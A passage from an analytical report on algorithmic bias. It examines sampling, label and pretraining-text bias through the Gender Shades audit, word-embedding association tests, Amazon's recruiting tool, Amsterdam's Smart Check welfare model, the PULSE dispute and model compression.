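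| | Men judged correctly | Women judged correctly | Correct among 900 men and 100 women | Correct among 500 men and 500 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 90% | 60% | 870 | 750 |
| Rule 2 | 80% | 95% | 815 | 875 |

With 900 men and 100 women, training selects rule 1, which is wrong about two women in every five. With equal numbers, it selects rule 2. This invented example contains no prejudiced judgments. Rule 1 is less accurate for women because the signs of a good applicant differ between the groups, and training favors the rule that fits the larger group.

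The remedy for sampling bias is to collect more examples from the underrepresented group. Another 800 women would bring the standard error for women down to the men's level and lead training to select rule 2. A developer who cannot find more women can count each of the 100 several times. This would also lead training to select rule 2, but it would not make the estimated rate more reliable, since the developer would still have data on only 100 women.

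The new examples must also resemble the people the system will assess. If all the women in the records had applied for secretarial posts, adding ten thousand similar records would do little to improve a model's predictions about women who apply to be engineers.

### An audit of face-analysis software

The main evidence on sampling bias from this period concerns programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined IJB-A and Adience, two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face software. Using a six-point dermatological scale, they found that 79.6 per cent of the people in IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of those in Adience had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of IJB-A.

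They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In April and May 2017 they ran these portraits through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified these shares of each group:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
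|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A test collection with few darker-skinned women can hide such differences. IBM's program was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Those mistakes add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate in a collection where these women are 4.4 per cent of the people, but 7.4 points in the parliamentary collection, where they are 21.3 per cent.

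The audit is strong evidence of how the products behaved while they were on sale. Buolamwini and Gebru expect error rates to be higher on everyday photographs, because the portraits show cooperative people in steady light. The audit is weaker evidence about the cause, because the companies' documentation did not mention what training data they had used. The two collections with few darker-skinned women were used for testing, so their make-up doesn't establish what any company trained its program on.

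Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out picture quality as a full explanation for the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, but the South African portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included people of many skin types. On the South African portraits alone, the programs still misclassified between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent of darker-skinned women. The paper suggests that skin colour may not be the whole problem, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

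A shortage of dark faces in the training data does not by itself explain the results for Face++. Its program misclassified 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower error rate than for lighter-skinned men. The company may have had many pictures of darker-skinned men and few of darker-skinned women, or the program may have classified most uncertain faces as male. Such a program uses a confidence cut-off to choose between "male" and "female", and moving the cut-off can reduce errors on women while increasing errors on men, without any new data. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for not letting customers adjust the cut-off.

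A company could have settled whether sampling bias caused its program's errors by retraining the program on a balanced set of faces and changing nothing else, just as the health study changed only the labels. Without such a test, sampling bias is an inference from the pattern of errors, though a reasonable one. Kusner and Loftus (2020) later made the same inference in general terms, writing in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that software which struggles to detect Black faces was "likely" trained largely on data representing white people.

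### Pretraining-text bias

A language model in pretraining has no applicants to rank and no patients to score. It works through a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the following sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words)

The lower the probability the model gave a word, the more that word adds to the loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

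Suppose a text contains 1,000 sentences beginning "The nurse picked up", of which 900 continue with "her" and 100 with "his". Using natural logarithms, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a total loss of 693 on those words. A model that gives "her" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 325, so training moves the model away from treating the two words equally. A model that exaggerates the pattern by giving "her" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 470, which is worse than the loss at 0.9.

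Training a model to predict the next word involves no judgment of merit, such as whether women make better nurses. No label is wrong either, because "her" really was the next word in 900 sentences. A writer's purpose affects the loss only through the surrounding words, so a racist claim otherwise counts the same whether its author believes it, quotes it or is about to refute it.

The model learns probabilities that depend on the preceding words, so it may give a slur a high probability after a page of abuse and almost none after an encyclopedia entry. The software that picks words from these probabilities also affects the output. If it always picks the most likely word, the model in the example will write "her" every time, even though one in ten sentences in its training text had "his".

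Adding more text from the same sources does not reduce this kind of bias, because the proportions stay the same. A developer can change the proportions by removing or rewriting passages before pretraining, or keep the text and change the model's behaviour through post-training. Relabelling, which worked for the hospital algorithm, has no direct counterpart here, because the text itself supplies what the model is trained to predict.

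### Word associations in web text

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, Science, 2017) did the most to establish that ordinary text passes on human associations to systems trained on it. Joanna Bryson also thought that Microsoft should have known better about Tay. The study examined word embeddings, which are older and simpler than chatbots. An embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The study's main embedding, GloVe, learned vectors of 300 numbers each from 840 billion words and other fragments of web text. GloVe learns from how often words occur near one another and does not predict the next word, as chatbots' language models do, so the study bears on pretraining-text bias by analogy.

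The study's Word Embedding Association Test imitates a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Caliskan and colleagues set out the method and results at length in a draft of August 2016. To test whether text links men with careers and women with families, they took eight male names M, eight female names F, eight career words A and eight family words B. For each name w, they computed how much closer it lies to the career words than to the family words:

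s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

d = (mean of s over M − mean of s over F) / standard deviation of s over all the names

To see whether chance could explain the result, the test divides the sixteen names into two groups of eight in other ways and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one. There are 12,870 possible divisions.

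For careers and families, the draft gives an effect size of 1.81 and a probability below one in a thousand that a random division would produce an effect at least as large. The same method gave 1.06 for associating men with mathematics and women with the arts, and 1.24 for science and the arts. Experiments on people had found all three associations, with effect sizes of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47. Caliskan and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of numbers, because the "subjects" in their test are words, not people.

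With two sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, so 1.81 means that the scores for male and female names hardly overlap. But d does not measure how large the difference in closeness is, because if every difference shrank to a tenth of its size, the standard deviation would shrink with it and d would stay the same. An effect size can therefore be near the maximum even when the associations are too weak to affect a product much. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

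Some of the associations are accurate descriptions of society. The draft compares how strongly the embedding associates 50 occupation words with women against the percentage of women in those occupations in American labour statistics for 2015, and finds a correlation of 0.90. This makes the associations harder to correct for, because a program that works out who "she" refers to in a sentence about a nurse may do better with the association, while a program that recommends people for nursing jobs should not use it. Anyone who removes such associations from the text before training makes that choice for every later use.

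The biases must have come from the text in some form, since GloVe had nothing else to learn from. Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests with a different embedding method trained on news articles and again found large effects, so the result does not depend on one program or one collection of text. But the method did affect the size of the biases. The draft reports that embeddings "substantially amplify the signal" in the raw counts of neighbouring words, and that earlier pilot work with raw counts gave much weaker results. They did not edit the text and train the same method again, which would have shown which passages the associations came from.

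The study illustrates harm with a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. The embedding places European-American names closer than African-American names to pleasant words, so the program would score a review lower if the actors had African-American names. The draft also claims that biases latent in language can replicate a known case of prejudice in inviting job candidates. But the test compares the positions of words. The study did not test any product, and no program in it chose between candidates.

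The draft states that an AI which learns from human language "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices", a sweeping version of the inherited-bias account. The published article's abstract makes a more restrained claim, that collections of text contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". In an April 2017 update to her blog, Bryson (2016) wrote that the published article was "way better and more accurate" and that the three were "slightly mortified by bits of" the draft, though she did not say which bits. Narayanan was also cautious about systems in use, saying in a University of Bath (2017) announcement that they "may be perpetuating historical patterns of bias".

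Researchers soon applied the same word lists to models closer to today's chatbots. GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, whereas newer models represent it differently in each sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) therefore put the words into short templates such as "T likes A", where T is a person and A is a subject such as mathematics, and measured bias from the probabilities the model assigned. This is closer to what a chatbot does, though short templates still differ from conversation.

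## Amazon's recruiting tool, 2014 to 2018, and the limits of the one report on it

Amazon's recruiting tool is the usual example of label bias in hiring, although no public source describes the labels. Nearly everything known about the tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 10 October 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They described the bias in some detail, but Dastin does not report what Amazon trained the models to predict, so several explanations of the bias are consistent with his article.

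### What the sources told Reuters

Amazon began the project in 2014 and set up a team in its Edinburgh engineering office that grew to about a dozen people. The tool rated job applicants from one to five stars, and the team also wanted it to search the web for people worth recruiting. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five for Amazon to hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

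By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for software development and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the penalised terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

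These claims do not all have the same support. Dastin attributes the star ratings to "some of the people" and the preference for certain verbs to one person. He gives no source for the central explanation, which is that Amazon trained the models to vet applicants by "observing patterns in resumes" it had received over ten years, most of them from men. This explanation presumably came from the same five people, but it may be Dastin's own summary of what they told him.

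Dastin gives no figures for the bias, such as what share of the résumés came from men, how many stars an applicant lost for the word "women's", or how many of the 500 models penalised it. His article includes a chart of the workforce at large technology companies, with a note that Amazon did not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical staff. Vice's *Amazon Pulled the Plug on an AI Recruitment Tool* cites 2014 diversity data in which 63 per cent of Amazon's employees were men, but that figure covers the whole workforce.

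### Why a shortage of women need not produce a penalty

The phrase about patterns in résumés describes what the models were trained on but not what they were trained to predict. Amazon may have trained them to predict who got an interview, who got a job, or how well employees later performed. It may instead have scored candidates only by how closely they resembled past ones. The difference matters because a shortage of women's résumés does not by itself cause a model that learns from hiring decisions to penalize women.

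Suppose that a company has 10,000 old applications, 9,000 from men and 1,000 from women, and that the word "women's" appears on 300 of the women's résumés. Here are two invented hiring histories:

| | Applications | Hires in history A | Hires in history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé contains "women's" | 300 | 30 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Résumé does not contain it | 9,700 | 970 (10%) | 970 (10%) |

A common method called logistic regression gives each word a weight according to how it changes the odds of being hired. If "women's" is the only word the model considers, its weight is:

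weight = ln(hires / rejections with the word) − ln(hires / rejections without the word)

In both histories, nine in ten applicants were men. In history A the weight is 0 because the word doesn't help predict who got hired. In history B the weight is ln(15/285) − ln(970/8,730) = −0.75, so the word cuts the odds of being hired roughly in half.

A model's weight for a word is unreliable when few résumés contain it. Amazon divided the work among 500 models, so each may have had few résumés with the word. If a model had only 20 of them and the true hiring rate was 10 per cent, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none of the applicants was hired, and the model would learn a heavy penalty for the word. There would also be a 13 per cent chance that four or more were hired, at least twice the expected number, and the model would learn to reward the word. Among 500 such models, about 61 would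 learn the heavy penalty by chance and about 66 would learn the reward. Dastin's sources mentioned only penalties. This suggests a systematic cause, although people checking a tool for discrimination are more likely to notice and remember penalties.

### Past decisions, resemblance and stand-in words

If Amazon trained the models on past hiring decisions or recruiters' ratings, the penalty would also require that recruiters had approved a smaller share of the applicants whose résumés contained "women's". Prejudice could have caused this, but so could a difference in who used the word. Applicants tend to list student clubs when they have little work experience, so if Amazon hired beginners less often, "women's chess club captain" would have predicted rejection even without prejudice against women. A model that considered each word separately would then penalise "women's", while one that weighed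 all the words together would put most of the penalty on "club" and "captain", which also appear on men's résumés.

Goodman (2018), then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software told to find résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. On this account, a shortage of women in that data is enough to make the tool penalize them, even if recruiters had treated every applicant fairly.

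Suppose, for example, that a tool scores each word by comparing how often it appears in past applicants' résumés and in the online profiles of people in the same line of work. Women are 10 per cent of the applicants and 30 per cent of the people with profiles, and 30 per cent of the women in each group use the word "women's". The word then appears in 3 per cent of the résumés and 9 per cent of the profiles. If the word's weight is the logarithm of that ratio, it is ln(3/9) = −1.10. This design uses past applicants as its model of merit, and it penalises the word only because the comparison group has a larger share of women. The company could remove the penalty by adding more women's résumés to the applicant group, but that would not help if the recruiters' decisions were at fault.

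The plan to search the web gives this explanation some support, because Amazon would have made no hiring decisions about people who had never applied. But Goodman's account is a commentator's inference, and it differs from Dastin's on the facts. She writes that Amazon used the résumés of its existing engineers, whereas Dastin refers to all résumés submitted to the company, which would include those of rejected applicants. She also writes that the project ended after a year. Dastin quotes her on the difficulty of suing an employer over automated hiring, not as a source on the tool.

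Words such as "executed" are often cited as part of the explanation too, because they can serve as clues to gender. Such clues are useful to a model only if something else, such as biased decisions or a preference for resemblance, has already made male applicants look better. If men and women with the same skills were equally likely to be hired, a verb would not score higher just because men used it more. These words therefore explain how a bias can survive the removal of "women's", but not where it came from.

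One such word hardly affects a ranking. Suppose recruiters hired 10 per cent of the 9,000 men and 5 per cent of the 1,000 women, and that "executed" appears on 40 per cent of men's résumés and 20 per cent of women's. The hiring rate is then 9.7 per cent for résumés with the verb and 9.4 per cent for those without it. Many such words together can be a much stronger clue to an applicant's sex. If there were ten of these verbs, each used independently of the others, a résumé with none of them would have a 66 per cent chance of coming from a woman, compared with 10 per cent for a résumé picked at random. A model with 50,000 terms has many such clues, so deleting a few of them may not remove the bias.

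Another possible explanation for the preference for "executed" is that recruiters liked applicants who described finished projects, and men were more likely to describe their work that way. The verb would then favour men without standing in for gender. Dastin had only one source for this detail, and it does not establish which explanation is right.

The low weight the tool gave to common programming skills helps only a little in choosing among the explanations. It is evidence against a tool that simply counted the terms a candidate shared with past applicants, because such a tool would have given common skills a lot of weight. It fits a model trained on hiring decisions, because both hired and rejected applicants would have had these skills. It also fits the comparison with online profiles of people in the same line of work, who would have had them too.

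The inherited-bias account is thus plausible for Amazon's tool but unproven. It is correct if the models learned from recruiters who underrated women. But the models may instead have scored applicants higher for resembling a mostly male group. In that case, the designers' choice of what to reward caused much of the bias, which could have happened even if the data contained no prejudiced judgments.

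### Why Amazon dropped the tool

Many readers thought Amazon withdrew the tool because it was biased. Goodman wrote that Amazon stopped using it when it became clear that the problem would not go away. Fortune (2018) also gave the bias as the first reason, and reported that the team had decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate. This is a stronger claim than that of Dastin's sources, who had told him only that the edits were no guarantee against this.

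The sources also said the tool failed at its basic task, often recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the data. They told Dastin that Amazon shut the project down when the technology was "returning results almost at random" and executives had lost hope for it. Amazon had known about the gender bias since 2015 but did not disband the team until around the start of 2017.

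Amazon's own explanation is similar. According to Vice, a spokesperson confirmed that the program had existed, and the company claimed that it found the bias in 2015 but cancelled the project later because the tool did not return strong enough candidates. A source at Amazon told The Verge that the company had abandoned the project for several reasons and had eventually fixed the gender bias. The trade magazine Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) also mentions many reasons, including a lack of strong candidates, but names no source. All three say that Amazon used the tool only in trials and never rolled it out to a larger group. Their wording is so close that they probably got it from the same press office, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

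Amazon had a reason to play down the bias. Goodman points out that American law forbids hiring tools that disproportionately reject women, even unintentionally, and a tool that works badly is less embarrassing than one that breaks the law. But the five anonymous sources, who had no obvious reason to protect the company, also said that the tool recommended the wrong people. Because they and Amazon agree on this, poor performance is the better-supported reason for the withdrawal.

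The test of causes from earlier in this report supports the same conclusion. Amazon would probably have dropped a tool with no gender bias if its results were still almost random, because it would have been useless. The company might also have dropped a tool that found excellent engineers but marked women down, though nobody has published evidence on this.

The claim that Amazon fixed the bias may be consistent with what Dastin's sources said, because engineers can remove every penalty they have found and still be unable to rule out others. But no test of the fix has been published, and the claim comes from one unnamed person at Amazon.

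A tool can be both biased and almost random. For example, if each applicant's rating were a random number of stars, minus half a star for the word "women's", the ratings would contain no information about ability but would still put some women at a disadvantage. The randomness may be partly due to the number of models. If each of the 500 models had one weight for each of its 50,000 terms, the team had 25 million weights to estimate, and there may have been too few résumés to estimate the weights of some of the models reliably.

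The random results are evidence against the popular idea that the tool learned Amazon's hiring habits too well. A model that closely imitated past recruiters would have recommended the kinds of people they had hired, most of whom were presumably qualified.

### Whether recruiters used it

Amazon's public response changed within two days. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reproduces an early version of the Reuters report, in which the company declined to comment on the tool but said it was committed to diversity. The final version adds Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates".

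Dastin's sources told him that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. He notes that Amazon did not dispute this. Both accounts can be true if "evaluate" means formally judging an applicant, not looking through a list of suggestions. The comment to The Verge that the tool was never used "independently" also leaves room for recruiters to have used it alongside other methods. It is unknown whether any woman missed an interview because of the tool.

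Amazon continued to pursue automated hiring. One of Dastin's sources said the company still used a much reduced version of the engine for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. Amazon has since written that, for some types of role, it uses machine learning to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés. It says it checks whether the results are fair across gender and race, but it gives no figures that outsiders could check.

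### Smart Check, a documented case from Amsterdam

There is much better evidence on Smart Check, a model that the city of Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for investigation. The city let Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project. The journalists received the code and several versions of the model. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

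The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, the model sent it to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

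The training data had two known weaknesses. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the labels may have been biased. The sample was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

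| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with Western nationality, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. Dastin does not say which measure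 Amazon used when it concluded that the tool's ratings were not gender-neutral.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model therefore did not simply copy the prejudices of the staff it was meant to replace. But its labels came from past investigations, so it could still have learned the investigators' mistakes, which may have differed from those of the caseworkers in the comparison.

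To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data by nationality. In an invented example, the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worth investigating. The developer counts each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 non-Western cases as 0.83. The developer reverses the weights for applicants labelled not worth investigating, counting each of the 60 Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25. Each group then has 50 weighted cases with each label, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

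After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city changed the weights and then measured the result, so this is experimental evidence that the link between nationality and the label in the training data had caused much of the bias. It does not show that the labels were wrong, because reweighting would have reduced the gap whether the staff had judged non-Western applicants unfairly or those applicants had really made more mistakes.

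Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the data by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of narrower groups, such as migrant women.

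The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction: women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation.

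Sampling bias probably explains the excess flags. A model trained on cases in which more than half deserved investigation will overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. Lighthouse Reports suggested that a higher cut-off would easily have fixed this, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men, or 15 per cent. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 women. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. The true numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size cannot measure such gaps precisely. Lighthouse Reports also cautions that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

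Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, but he and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The model also did no better than caseworkers, which weakened the case for continuing. Bias and poor performance are therefore possible reasons for the withdrawal of both Smart Check and Amazon's tool, but in Amsterdam the responsible official publicly cited bias.

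The city went back to having caseworkers select applications, although its own analysis had found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

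## The dispute of 2020 and 2021 over whether bias comes from data or from design

Amsterdam's data scientists looked for Smart Check's bias in its training data and tried to correct it there. Two years earlier, in June 2020, AI researchers had argued publicly over whether training data is the right place to look for bias. The argument began when PULSE, an image tool from Duke University, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had audited face-analysis software with Joy Buolamwini, objected that data alone does not explain the harm such systems cause.

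### How PULSE made its faces

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that turns a tiny picture of a face into a sharp one. A 16-by-16 picture has 256 pixels and the finished picture has more than a million, so the program has to invent almost all the detail. Many different faces would shrink to the same tiny picture.

PULSE takes its faces from StyleGAN, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture of an imaginary person, G(z). StyleGAN had learned to do this from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. PULSE starts with a random z and adjusts it in 100 steps to reduce this quantity:

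error = ‖shrink(G(z)) − input‖

If the error becomes small enough, PULSE returns the face. PULSE's developers told Vice that the tool was never trained on a dataset, because it only searches through the faces that StyleGAN can make. The white version of Obama could therefore have come from StyleGAN's training pictures or design, or from the way PULSE searched.

### The exchange between LeCun and Gebru

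On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user shared a version of PULSE that anyone could run, and another user posted the image of a white Obama the next day. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that the tool also gave distinctly white faces to the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

LeCun responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ consists mainly of pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru answered, "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

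LeCun then said that he had not meant data was the only cause. The Gradient quotes his list of five causes: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the objective it is trained on, and the way people deploy it. He still thought data was the main one. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of a picture a program would use, and their choices introduced bias, but modern networks learn the features from the raw picture. In his view, choosing one general type of network over another would not favour any group of people. He recommended showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. He also thought bias mattered much more in a deployed product than in an academic paper.

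Gebru's objection was partly about what counts as an explanation. In a tutorial that month, which VentureBeat quotes, she said that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. She asked researchers to consider how people use their technology to marginalise others. By that standard, even an error-free face-recognition program could do harm if the police used it mainly against one group.

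Other researchers made narrower objections. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, argued that LeCun's framing excused algorithm designers from examining their own assumptions. David Ha of Google wrote that if researchers measure progress on biased data, they will come to favour methods that suit such data, so telling engineers to retrain later doesn't help. Another researcher pointed out that LeCun's own remedy of equalising the categories is an algorithmic choice. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the developers' failure to test the tool on people of colour was "astounding".

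LeCun and Gebru were therefore answering different questions for much of the week. He was explaining why one program produced one kind of picture, while she was objecting to a general habit of ending the discussion with that kind of explanation. The argument was also about tone. LeCun ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for a less emotional discussion, which many readers found condescending towards an expert in the subject. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), he left the site the following Sunday.

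### Tests of the competing explanations

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tried to rule out explanations one by one. They saw no effect when they changed the region of StyleGAN's inputs that PULSE searched, or when they started the search from more random points in case it was missing suitable faces. They then checked whether PULSE failed more often to find any matching face for some groups. It found a match for 79.2 per cent of pictures of Black people, 83.4 per cent of pictures of white people, and 87.0 to 90.2 per cent of pictures of people from five other groups. Such failures can't explain why Asian faces came out white, since PULSE found matches for Asian people more often than for white people.

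Menon and colleagues concluded by elimination that the bias came from StyleGAN. They cite a count by other researchers in which 72.6 per cent of the faces it generated were white and 10.1 per cent were Black. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they did not retrain StyleGAN on other pictures to test it. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reported that the researchers had trained the system on more diverse data and reached an accuracy of 79 to 90 per cent. But those figures are the success rates above, which measure how often the original system found any match, whatever race the face appeared to be.

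The artist Mario Klingemann disputed their conclusion. He used the same StyleGAN model with a different search method and got more varied faces from the blurred image of Obama just by changing the random starting point. This conflicts with what Menon and colleagues found when they tried more starting points. Klingemann showed only a few pictures, and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their test, so the disagreement remained open.

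Later experiments tested both sides' claims more directly. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 photographs, in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the people were Black and the rest white. In each case, the racial proportions of the generated faces matched those of the training set within sampling error. This supports LeCun's prediction about Senegal, at least for the generator.

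But a common setting called truncation changed the proportions. The generator first converts its random numbers into a second list, w, and truncation moves w towards the average list, w̄:

new w = w̄ + t × (w − w̄)

At t = 1 truncation changes nothing, and at t = 0 every picture shows the same average face. Engineers use values in between because the faces look more realistic, and the study's raters preferred them. In a sample of FFHQ, raters classed 69 per cent of the people as white and 4 per cent as Black. Without truncation, a generator trained on FFHQ also produced about 4 per cent Black faces. At t = 0.5 it produced none in the sample. Truncation enlarges whichever racial majority the training data contain, so it increased the Black majority in the output of a generator trained mostly on Black faces.

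Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain why a search like PULSE's can do the same. Suppose that 80 per cent of all pictures show dogs and 20 per cent show cats, and that a blurred picture is never more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Even for the most cat-like picture, the probability of a dog is then:

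P(dog | picture) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always picks the more probable animal will turn every cat into a dog. Posterior sampling instead picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would return a cat for this picture one time in three.

Jalal and colleagues trained generators on unequal numbers of cats and dogs and compared the two methods on pictures of 8 by 8 pixels:

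| | PULSE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20% cats: cats turned into dogs | 101 of 125 | 70 of 125 |
| Trained on 20% cats: dogs turned into cats | 10 of 500 | 59 of 500 |
| Trained on 80% cats: cats turned into dogs | 1 of 500 | 71 of 500 |
| Trained on 80% cats: dogs turned into cats | 123 of 125 | 94 of 125 |

Reversing the proportions of cats and dogs in the data reversed which animal PULSE got wrong, as LeCun would have predicted. Switching to posterior sampling, with the data still 80 per cent dogs, kept 31 of the 101 cats from being turned into dogs, as his critics would have predicted. Both data and method therefore pass the test for a cause. Posterior sampling still turned more than half of the cats into dogs, and it made more mistakes in total than PULSE, 129 against 111. The choice between the methods depends on whether making fewer mistakes overall matters more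 than spreading them evenly, which can't be decided from the data.

Jalal and colleagues also show a reconstruction of Obama that looks more like him than PULSE's does, but they made it with a different generator, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the method.

### Hooker's argument about model design

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the general case against LeCun's view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She argued that developers often can't correct the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she thought that to do so they must know in advance which attributes matter and have complete and reliable labels for them. Where these conditions aren't met, developers can also reduce the harm through the model's design, though they can add to it there without noticing.

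Her main example is compression, which makes a trained network small enough to run on a phone. One method, pruning, sets most of the network's weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. The weights that matter most for average accuracy tend to preserve patterns that occur in thousands of training pictures, because those patterns affect many of the network's answers. A rare kind of picture may depend on weights that affect few other answers. If pruning removes those weights, the network can no longer handle the rare pictures, but its average accuracy hardly changes.

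Experiments by Hooker and her colleagues on image classifiers found this pattern. The following figures are invented to show how an average can hide it:

| | Common kind (9,900 pictures) | Rare kind (100 pictures) | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 95.0% correct | 80% correct | 94.85% correct |
| Compressed network | 94.9% correct | 50% correct | 94.45% correct |

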